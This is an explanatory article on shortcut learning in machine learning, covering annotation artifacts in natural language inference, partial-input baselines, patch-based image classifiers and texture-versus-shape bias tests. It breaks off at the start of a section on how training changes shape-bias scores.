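# How much of AI models' performance rests on shallow local cues

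## Local cues, shortcuts and intended solutions

In machine learning, shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well on a test by using an easy feature that happens to accompany the right answer, without having the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. How often this happens affects how far we can trust two inferences people routinely make about AI systems. They take good scores as evidence of a general capability, meaning one that holds across the range of cases its name covers, including unfamiliar ones. They also take good behaviour as evidence that a system has learned the intended goal, when it may have learned a proxy goal, which coincided with the intended goal during training but can differ from it afterwards.

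The standard example is a cow on grass. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. It labelled cows on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so grass predicts the label nearly as well as the animal does. A few photographs are weak evidence, but the researchers also measured the effect systematically. They trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from other sites in the same region. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, still more than twice as high at the unfamiliar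 sites. Scenery is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although the crops still include some background and lighting also differs between sites.

The text example comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the premise that a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The premise entails that there are at least three people on the dock, and it leaves open whether she sells the sticks to provide for her family. The hypothesis that she is not taking money for any of them is a contradiction, and it contains the word "not". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen,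 2019) points out that a model might learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not", because the word appears so often in the contradictions in standard training sets.

This happens because paid workers wrote the hypotheses, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a boy in a large pool, which becomes "Nobody is in a pool". In that paper's data, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled a contradiction. A pattern like this, which comes from how a dataset was written or labelled and gives away the answer, is called an annotation artifact. Training does little to correct a model that relies on it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that, of 206,175 training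 examples from MultiNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, only 1,521 are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model that got all of them wrong would lose less than one percentage point of training accuracy.

A model learns from training data, and researchers then score it on test data that they held back. A benchmark is a test that many groups share so that they can compare models. The best-known one in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. Large language models learn mostly by next-token prediction, which means predicting the next word or piece of a word in a text. Small cues help there too, since after "once upon a" the next word is nearly always "time", whatever the story is about. A test is in-distribution if its items come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come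 from a different one. The wildlife cameras provided one test of each kind.

### Local, shallow and spurious

These three words often travel together in criticism of AI models, as though they meant the same thing. They don't.

A local cue is a feature that a model can compute from a small part of the input, such as an image patch or a few adjacent words, without relating it to the rest. Such a cue can be good evidence, as fur texture is for a cat. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, built a classifier that could only add up evidence from small patches, with no information about how the patches fit together, and then looked at which patches counted most. For flamingos it was the beak, which is reasonable evidence, although the classifier sometimes confused storks with flamingos. For the tench, a large fish,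 it was often human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for photographs. Both cues are equally local, but fingers are weaker evidence of a tench than a beak is of a flamingo.

A shallow heuristic is a simple rule that gives the right answer on most examples and the wrong answer on an identifiable class of others. Treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction is both shallow and local. McCoy and colleagues describe another rule, that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of the premise's own words. This rule is shallow but hardly local, because applying it requires comparing two whole sentences.

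A cue is "spurious" if it should not count, and a spurious cue can fill the entire input. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied neural networks that read chest X-rays from several hospital systems. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of each image. The token's appearance varies by hospital, and some hospitals have more pneumonia patients than others, so the token could serve as a local cue. But when the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital and divided the images into 49 regions, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty, so painting out the token would not have removed the cue.

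Statisticians reserve the word "spurious" for correlations that are not causal. Machine-learning researchers frequently use it without a formal definition, according to *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022). In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers and found causal definitions in only 4% of them. Researchers far more often called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is not one that a human would use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

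A recent formal definition belongs to the generalisation camp. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part c and a spurious part s, with y as the thing to predict. The definition then amounts to two conditions:

P_train(y | c, s) ≠ P_train(y | c)

P_deploy(y | c, s) = P_deploy(y | c)

In training, s carries information about the answer that c lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This distinction is clear, but someone still has to specify the deployment conditions. Bell and Wang note that no correlation holds under every conceivable change of conditions, so requiring models to generalise without limits would make every correlation spurious.

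A model whose answers depend on a single word isn't necessarily taking a shortcut, because the correct answer may depend on that word too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) contrasts the director's name in a film review with the word "not". Changing the name leaves the review's verdict the same, so a model should ignore it. Deleting "not" from a sentence may well change the sentence's relation to the premise, so even a perfect reader has to rely on it. The paper describes this difference with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a feature changes the correct label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature produces the label where it did not hold before. The director's name is low on both, while "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A model goes wrong if it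 relies on "not" alone, for instance by misreading a double negation, but an experiment that only shows the word affects the model's answers does not show this error.

### Four groups of decision rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term "shortcut". It classifies the rules a model might learn by how well they generalize. It illustrates this with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

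Most conceivable rules fail everywhere. "Answer star if there is a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules, such as a list of the training pictures with their labels, work only on the training set, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Shortcuts succeed on the training data and on in-distribution tests, but fail when conditions change in ways the designers meant the model to handle. In the toy task, going by location is a shortcut, and so is counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. The intended solution, the rule the designers wanted the model to learn, is to go by shape, which still works when conditions change in those ways.

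Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on this task. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing once stars and moons could appear anywhere, so it had learned to classify by location. Nothing in the training data indicated that it should classify by shape. The outcome also depended on the kind of network. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position.

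An out-of-distribution test reveals a shortcut only if it changes the cue that the shortcut relies on. Varying the size of objects would expose a model that counts pixels but not one that relies on location, so a model can pass one such test and still not have learned the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on what people want, and that nobody can write it down for complex problems, which is why people train models on examples.

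### Sufficiency, use and dependence

Once someone has found a cue, there are three claims they might make about it. Sufficiency: the cue alone is enough to score well. Use: this particular model relies on the cue. Dependence: this model fails without it. Sufficiency is a fact about the test, and it can be true before anyone has trained a serious model. (It is also a different thing from the probability of sufficiency above, which concerns what a word does to the correct label.)

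The X-ray study by Zech and colleagues has evidence on sufficiency, use and dependence. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York were labelled positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861 on the pooled test data, so the hospital cue was sufficient for a high score. To test whether the network used this cue, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how unequal the two hospitals' pneumonia rates were. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 on outside data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored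 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana, which shows that it relied more on the cue when the cue was more predictive. The network depended on the cue only partly, since the version trained on all the data from both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, still far above guessing. The size of that fall is uncertain because the Indiana set had just 39 positive cases.

A model may not use a cue even when that cue is enough to answer the question. Inferring use from sufficiency is the most common mistake here, and *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) shows why it is wrong. On SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 premise and hypothesis pairs, they trained one model on the hypotheses alone. Such a partial-input baseline measures how much of a test a model can solve with only part of each question. It scored 70%, and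 the same kind of model with both sentences scored 91%. These scores don't show that the second model got most of its correct answers from the hypothesis alone.

So they took items that a simple model had already answered correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". If the new premise has her riding the ox in the Sahara, the label becomes entailment. A model that answered from the hypothesis would give the old label and fail. The full model got at least 76% right for five of the six possible label changes, but 42% for neutral to entailment, so the artifacts had some influence on it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later covered more tasks and found that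 full-input models sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. *UNMASK* (2026) applies this distinction to auditing text classifiers. Its method first looks for attributes that correlate with the labels, then tests which of them the trained model exploits.

Use and dependence can come apart as well. Take a test of 100 items with three possible labels, where an easy cue points to some label on every item and to the right one on 92. A model that only follows the cue scores 92. A model that has the intended solution but slips at random on 8% of items also scores about 92. So does an opportunist, a model that follows the cue whenever there is one and otherwise works the item out, with the same 8% of slips. Another hundred items from the same source would not help to tell them apart, but other kinds of item would:

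| Expected score on 100 new items | Same source | Cue removed | Cue points to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-follower | 92 | 33 | 0 |
| Intended solution with random slips | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opportunist | 92 | 92 | 0 |

Cue suppression means removing or weakening a cue and measuring how much accuracy falls. It detects the pure cue-follower, which then has to guess, but not the opportunist, which uses the cue without depending on it. Detecting the opportunist requires a cue-conflict test, in which two cues (here, the easy cue and the real evidence) point to different answers. The original test contains eight conflict items, and the model with the intended solution would miss all eight only about twice in a billion tries. An analyst who already suspected the cue could therefore separate these idealised models without writing new items. Real models mix strategies, though, and eight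 items are too few to measure a mixture.

Writing the new items is harder than it looks in the table. Deleting a cue like "not" can change the correct answer, so the experimenter has to keep the word and change the text around it. Joshi and colleagues warn that this introduces new words and constructions, which may themselves cause a model to fail.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested how much BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, relied on shallow cues. Each item in their dataset gives a claim and a reason, and the model must choose which of two unstated assumptions connects them. BERT reached 77% in its best run, against 80% for untrained people. When the researchers showed it only the two assumptions, without the argument, its best run still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one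 of the two assumptions in 64% of items. In those items, the assumption containing "not" was correct 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption correct, so that each word appeared equally often in correct and incorrect assumptions. BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that nearly all of its above-chance performance on the original test depended on such cues.

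Researchers now run the same kind of check on robots. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes training a robot with instruction A always paired with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B, then testing it with the pairs swapped. The experimenters count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue separately from how often it succeeds at the instructed task, which distinguishes reliance on the shortcut from poor execution.

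Models with similar headline scores can still behave very differently. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text descriptions. In one test, the models classify a car as an urban or country type after the researchers have pasted it onto a city or country background beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The paper reports each model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handles worst. Three models with ImageNet scores of 83.0%, 83.1% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 86.4% and 73.6% respectively on this measure. ImageNet and the car test are different tasks, so this comparison is looser than the one in the table. But random guessing between two answers would score about 50%, and 31.2% is what one would expect if the surroundings often led the model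 to the wrong answer.

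## Classifiers that see only fragments of the input

The most direct way to test whether a cue is enough to score well is to remove everything else. Researchers cut every training and test example down to one part of the input, train a new model on those fragments, and score it. A high score means that a model can do well on the test without the missing part. Of the two best-known experiments of this kind, one removed the arrangement of the parts in photographs, and the other removed the premise from inference problems.

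### Photographs as bags of patches

Before deep neural networks took over image recognition, many of the best systems used "bags of features". They classified a picture by counting how often each of a set of small visual patterns occurred in it, regardless of position, much as one might guess a document's topic from its word counts. These systems reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, meaning that the right category was among their five highest-ranked guesses for 75% of the pictures.

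Brendel and Bethge rebuilt this idea inside ResNet-50, a standard modern convolutional network, to make BagNet, the patch-based classifier that used fingers as evidence of a tench. Many of ResNet-50's filters cover 3 × 3 positions, and stacking them widens the area each unit responds to until it covers most of the picture. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these with 1 × 1 filters, which do not widen the area. As a result, each unit in even the last convolutional layer responds only to a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version. The picture is 224 pixels a side, so a 33-pixel square covers about 2% of it.

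BagNet classifies a picture in four steps:

1. For each patch, the network computes 2,048 numbers that describe its contents.
2. A linear classifier, which just takes weighted sums of those numbers, turns them into an evidence score for each of the 1,000 categories.
3. BagNet averages each category's scores over all the patches.
4. The category with the highest average wins.

The classifier's answer therefore depends on which patches an image contains, not where they are. No patch affects how much another contributes to that answer.

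BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower figure is about the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the field's turn to deep learning. The exact strength of the evidence in each patch mattered little, since top-5 accuracy stayed within three or four points of the original for some thresholds when Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with a one if it passed the threshold and a zero if it didn't. Top-5 is a lenient measure, because a classifier that can't tell a flamingo from a stork may still get credit for both. Still, the result shows that a model can do most of this task without relating the parts of a picture to one another.

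### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNet

BagNet's score is evidence about ImageNet, not about the networks people were using. To study those networks, Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with VGG-16, an older and simpler design, and with the deeper ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169.

Brendel and Bethge first compared the scores that the models gave to each category. BagNet's scores correlated with VGG-16's at 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel patches and 0.88 for 33-pixel patches. They call this only a first hint, and it is a weak one, because two models that are usually right about the same pictures will have correlated scores even if they compute them differently.

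The researchers ran a more informative test with scrambled pictures. They used a texture-synthesis algorithm to make new pictures with nearly the same local features as the originals, but in different places. People find many of these pictures hard to recognise. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, so it can classify most pictures without their global arrangement. The algorithm does not work for ResNet and DenseNet, for reasons that were not fully clear at the time, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

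The third comparison tests whether a network adds up evidence from separate parts, as BagNet does. For BagNet, a picture of five loose wheels would carry more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle. Let ℓ(x) be the score for a category given picture x, and let δᵢ be the change made by masking one small region i. If the masked regions are further apart than BagNet's patch size, then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δᵢ)]

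The left side is the fall in the score when all the masks are applied together, and the right side is the sum of the falls when each mask is applied alone. The two sides can differ in a network that relates parts to one another. For example, hiding a bicycle's wheel or its frame alone might barely lower the score, but hiding both could lower it sharply. Brendel and Bethge masked every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the picture, and measured how well the two sides correlated. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

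Another masking test gave a similar pattern. The researchers hid the hundred 8-pixel squares that 33-pixel BagNet rated most important and recorded the average probability that each network still gave to its leading category. The masking affected the deeper networks less, with averages of 0.29 for ResNet-50, 0.36 for DenseNet-169 and 0.39 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.19 for VGG-16. In the three deeper networks, hiding BagNet's squares lowered the probabilities more than hiding those chosen by four standard methods with access to the networks' internals, so all these networks rely on many of the same parts of the image.

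Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks improved on the old bag-of-features systems mostly through better tuning rather than by making decisions differently. Their own evidence makes this a fair description of VGG-16 but a doubtful one of the deeper networks.

It is even more doubtful that some later models rely only on fragments of the input. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches. For example, the patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model gets credit only if it names both pictures correctly from nine categories, so guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNet scored near chance, as its design implies. A transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 23.6%, while one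 trained on photographs paired with text scored 77.8%, although their ImageNet accuracy was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%).

Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, a model that scored 84.1% on ImageNet and 61.1% on the anagrams. When they let each patch in a middle layer exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply. When they allowed only exchanges with more distant patches, it barely changed. So a model that does well on a test solvable from small patches alone can still use the arrangement of those patches. The anagrams don't show how much such a model relies on arrangement in ordinary photographs, because arrangement is the only useful cue in an anagram. Measuring that reliance requires pictures in which local cues and arrangement conflict.

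### Inference without the premise

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts single words and adjacent pairs of words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres of text as the training data and 52.3% on the test set with different genres.

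To see which words gave the labels away, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 3% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If the two were unrelated, 1% of hypotheses would be contradictions containing the word. If the real figure is 2.5%, the PMI is log 2.5, or about 0.9. The researchers first added 100 to the raw counts to keep rare words from topping the list by chance.

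The words near the top suggest how the paid writers worked:

- For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar), blurred the numbers ("some", "at least") or left out a person's sex.
- For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail that the premise did not settle, often an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", or a purpose.
- For a contradiction, they negated something or chose an incompatible activity. "Sleeping" contradicts almost anything that people do in photographs, and SNLI's premises are photo captions. "Cat" was common too, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

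Some of this may have come from the instructions. Their sample premise was about two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers mentioned animals outdoors, puppies running "to catch a stick" and pets sitting on a couch. Length was also a cue. Counting punctuation marks as words, about half of SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

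Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so no single word contributes much to the classifier's score, which comes from combining many small cues. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that many of these cues are short phrases. In their data, 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. A classifier given only patterns of up to three nearby words reached 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for single words alone and 67.2% for fastText. These patterns are local cues in the strict sense, and they account for nearly all of the premise-blind classifier's accuracy.

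Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set in two. Items that the premise-blind classifier got right were Easy, and the rest were Hard. They ran three of the best inference models of the time, which did read the premise, on both parts:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
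| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(The MultiNLI figures are for the test set with familiar genres.) They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is real but supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers defined Hard items as those the premise-blind classifier got wrong, so a model that copied it would get every one wrong, yet these models got 69% to 73% of the SNLI ones right. Hard items may also be harder for other reasons, such as unusual wording or a disputable label.

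Liu and colleagues later ran newer models on the same Hard items. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored 82.7% on them and 91.7% on the full SNLI test. They also built a stricter subset, keeping only items in which every strongly predictive phrase points to a wrong label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on this subset and 98.9% on items where all such phrases point to the right label. The stricter subset comes close to a cue-conflict test made from existing items, and the scores suggest that the phrases still influenced RoBERTa but did not decide most of its answers.

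### Other datasets, and data written by models

SNLI and MultiNLI are bad cases, but some other inference datasets have the same problem. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten inference datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. Its proportional gains were largest on the two datasets whose hypotheses people had been asked to write, where it scored 69% against 34% on SNLI and about 55% against 35% on MultiNLI. On the other four, the gains ranged from 4 to 21 percentage points.

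Grammatical errors could be cues, as well as individual words. In one dataset, FN+, a program had made the hypotheses by swapping a word for a supposed paraphrase, and bad paraphrases often left broken English such as "That is the way the system creations". The network seems to have used this cue. In a sample of hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

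The network scored 86.6% on the SPR dataset, above the best published result of 80.6%, which came from a system that read both sentences. Many of SPR's hypotheses claim that someone or something was sentient, or was aware of an event. "Experts were sentient" is very likely true and "The campaign was sentient" very likely false, whatever the premise. These cues reflect real facts about experts and campaigns, and Poliak and colleagues accept that a model that relies on them is not exactly wrong. A high partial-input score therefore shows that a model can do well on the test without the rest of the input, but someone has to examine the cues to decide whether they are artifacts.

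Replacing the paid writers with language models does not remove the problem, and may make it worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) the same instructions as SNLI's writers and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the three new datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A simple word-counting classifier using only ten words scored above 60% on each new dataset, but on SNLI the same method barely beat always guessing the most common label. The models also repeated themselves; GPT-4, for example, used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times.

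A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 apparently repeated many of the paid writers' patterns, and did so more consistently. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left GPT-4's output unfiltered, whereas most published datasets of this kind go through some quality control.

### The debate over partial-input baselines

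We can't safely conclude from a low score on these baselines that a dataset is clean, or from a high score that models trained on it rely on shallow cues. After 2018, people also began using the baselines to draw both conclusions.

Gururangan and colleagues warned that the Hard items still contain artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed items, where it becomes a cue for those labels. Filtering also throws away real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". They thought balancing the cues across the labels might be better than deleting them.

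Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made the more general point that an artifact can be spread over both sentences. They imagined adding one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair gives away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
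| C in premise | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E in premise | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every code word appears equally often with every label, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. In a dataset of just these nine pairs, a model that reads one sentence can only guess, but a model that reads both can score 100% by learning the table, without understanding either sentence.

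A milder effect occurs in real data. Feng and colleagues gave the last noun of the premise to a BERT model that otherwise saw only the hypothesis. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one item that it newly solved, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". In the training captions, children near a camera tend to be smiling. Gururangan and colleagues had already reported another cue that requires both sentences to detect. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. McCoy and colleagues built their test of word-matching rules around such cues.

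A baseline can also fail because it is too weak. In one of the ten datasets studied by Poliak and colleagues, the premise is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and the hypothesis replaces the pronoun with one of its possible referents, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." The hypothesis contains nearly everything in the premise, so a well-informed reader could usually answer from it alone. The hypothesis-only network scored 49.95%, the same as always guessing the most common label.

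*SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores between 21% and 29%. It takes these scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from guessing, as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the models had no opportunity to learn the dataset's artifacts unless they had first trained on its hypotheses. F1 also penalises a model for giving the same label repeatedly, so a model that sensibly answered "neutral" whenever it had no premise could easily score below 33.3%.

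The other inference, that a high baseline score means the full model is cheating, assumes that a model uses give-aways whenever they are enough to get the right answer. Srikanth and Rudinger compare the baseline to a student who learns from examples with the relevant context cut out, and so can learn only the give-aways. A student with the complete examples may learn to do the task properly, even where the give-aways would have been enough. Their experiment with rewritten premises indicates that this is largely what happened with their full model, RoBERTa. It got 73% of the rewritten SNLI items right on average, while a word-counting model that also received both sentences got 16%. They call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which seems right.

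*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* automates this experiment and shows that a model can use the full input even when part of it is often enough to predict the answer. The test takes items that a model has labeled "entailment" or "contradiction", replaces the premise with one from another random item, and counts how often the model's answer changes. The answer should nearly always change, because two unrelated sentences are neutral. Models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers only 47% to 82% of the time, so they were often ignoring the premise. In the equivalent test on three reading-comprehension datasets, models changed their answers more than 95% of the time, even though classifiers that saw only part of the input beat always guessing the most common answer by 32 to 71 points on those datasets.

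Accuracy did not reveal the difference either. The same paper reports that T5-large, a Google language model, scored 89.3% on MultiNLI and changed its answer for 71.5% of the swapped premises. After training that included mismatched pairs labelled "neutral", it still scored 89.3% but changed its answer for 99.7% of the swapped premises. This does not prove that the retrained model learned the intended solution, because a model that only checked whether the two sentences share words would also pass.

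Whether a model uses a sufficient cue can depend on whether it trained on data containing that cue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied tests in which a language model reads the log of an AI agent's failed multi-step task and must name the step that went wrong. In one set of 311 logs, the test's makers had created each failure by injecting an error, which left the later steps without written reasoning in all but one log. Picking the last step with reasoning was therefore right 310 times. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation was right on all 311.

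GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, with no training on these logs, scored 59% and 57%, far below what they would have scored by following either cue. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so that the last step with reasoning was no longer the faulty one, the two models lost 4 and 9 points. Two small open models that Xu and Gao had trained on the test's labels scored at least 99.7% on the original logs but lost between 31 and 99 points with the added reasoning. Before that training, Qwen3-8B, one of the two, had lost only 4.5 points from the same change.

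## Texture and shape in image recognition

A network could recognize a cat in an ordinary photograph by its fur or its outline, so a correct answer doesn't show which one it used. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) on pictures in which the two conflict. The best-known picture has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, the network that BagNet modifies, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

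Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks recognise objects by surface texture and largely ignore shape. Later work has shown that this result depends heavily on how the networks are trained, which test images are used and how the responses are scored.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers made their pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that combines the layout of one picture with the surface of another:

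1. A trained network processes the cat photograph, and the algorithm records how its filters respond at each position. This record preserves the layout.
2. The same network processes the elephant skin, and the algorithm records how strongly each pair of filters responds together over the whole picture. This record ignores position, so it describes the wrinkles but not where they are.
3. The algorithm adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its responses fit both records.

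The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 other pictures. Most of these showed patches of skin or fur or, for manufactured objects, many copies of the object side by side. All four networks classified all of these pictures correctly, so they could recognise both cues when they appeared separately.

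Volunteers saw each combined picture for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise that limited further processing. They then clicked on one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right answer and did not mention shape or texture. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16 for the networks.

When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The networks had also done much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, but that could be because they had trained on photographs. The combined pictures look more like photographs, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Geirhos and colleagues note that both people and networks found a substantial fraction of these pictures hard to recognise.

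### The shape-bias score

These percentages are shape-bias scores. If a model gives the shape's category for S pictures and the texture's category for T pictures, then

shape bias = S / (S + T)

The shape bias formula leaves out every picture for which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. A network whose answers match the shape in 60 of 100 pictures and the texture in 20 has a shape bias of 60/80, or 0.75. A network that matches the shape in 6, the texture in 2 and neither in the other 92 also scores 0.75, although it can hardly recognise anything.

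A second weakness of the shape-bias score is that it rises when a model gets worse at recognising textures, even if it gets no better at recognising shapes. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) report the two kinds of answer separately in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their standard ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, which gave it a shape bias of 19.5%. When they reduced half of the training pictures to edge maps, shape answers rose only to 12.8%, while texture answers fell to 38.9%. The shape bias rose to 24.8%, mostly because the model named the texture less often.

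Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, gradually reduced the precision of networks' internal numbers from 32 bits to 2. The networks became less accurate on ImageNet, but their shape bias on the 2018 cue-conflict pictures went up. On a new benchmark that scores shape and texture separately, both scores went down.

Kim and colleagues also object to the 16-category grouping. If a network's first guess is "rabbit", which isn't one of the 16, the test discards it and may record "cat" instead. With all 1,000 categories allowed, the convolutional networks they tested named the shape in 4% of the 2018 pictures and the texture in 21%, on average, so their first guess was usually neither.

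### Training changes the score

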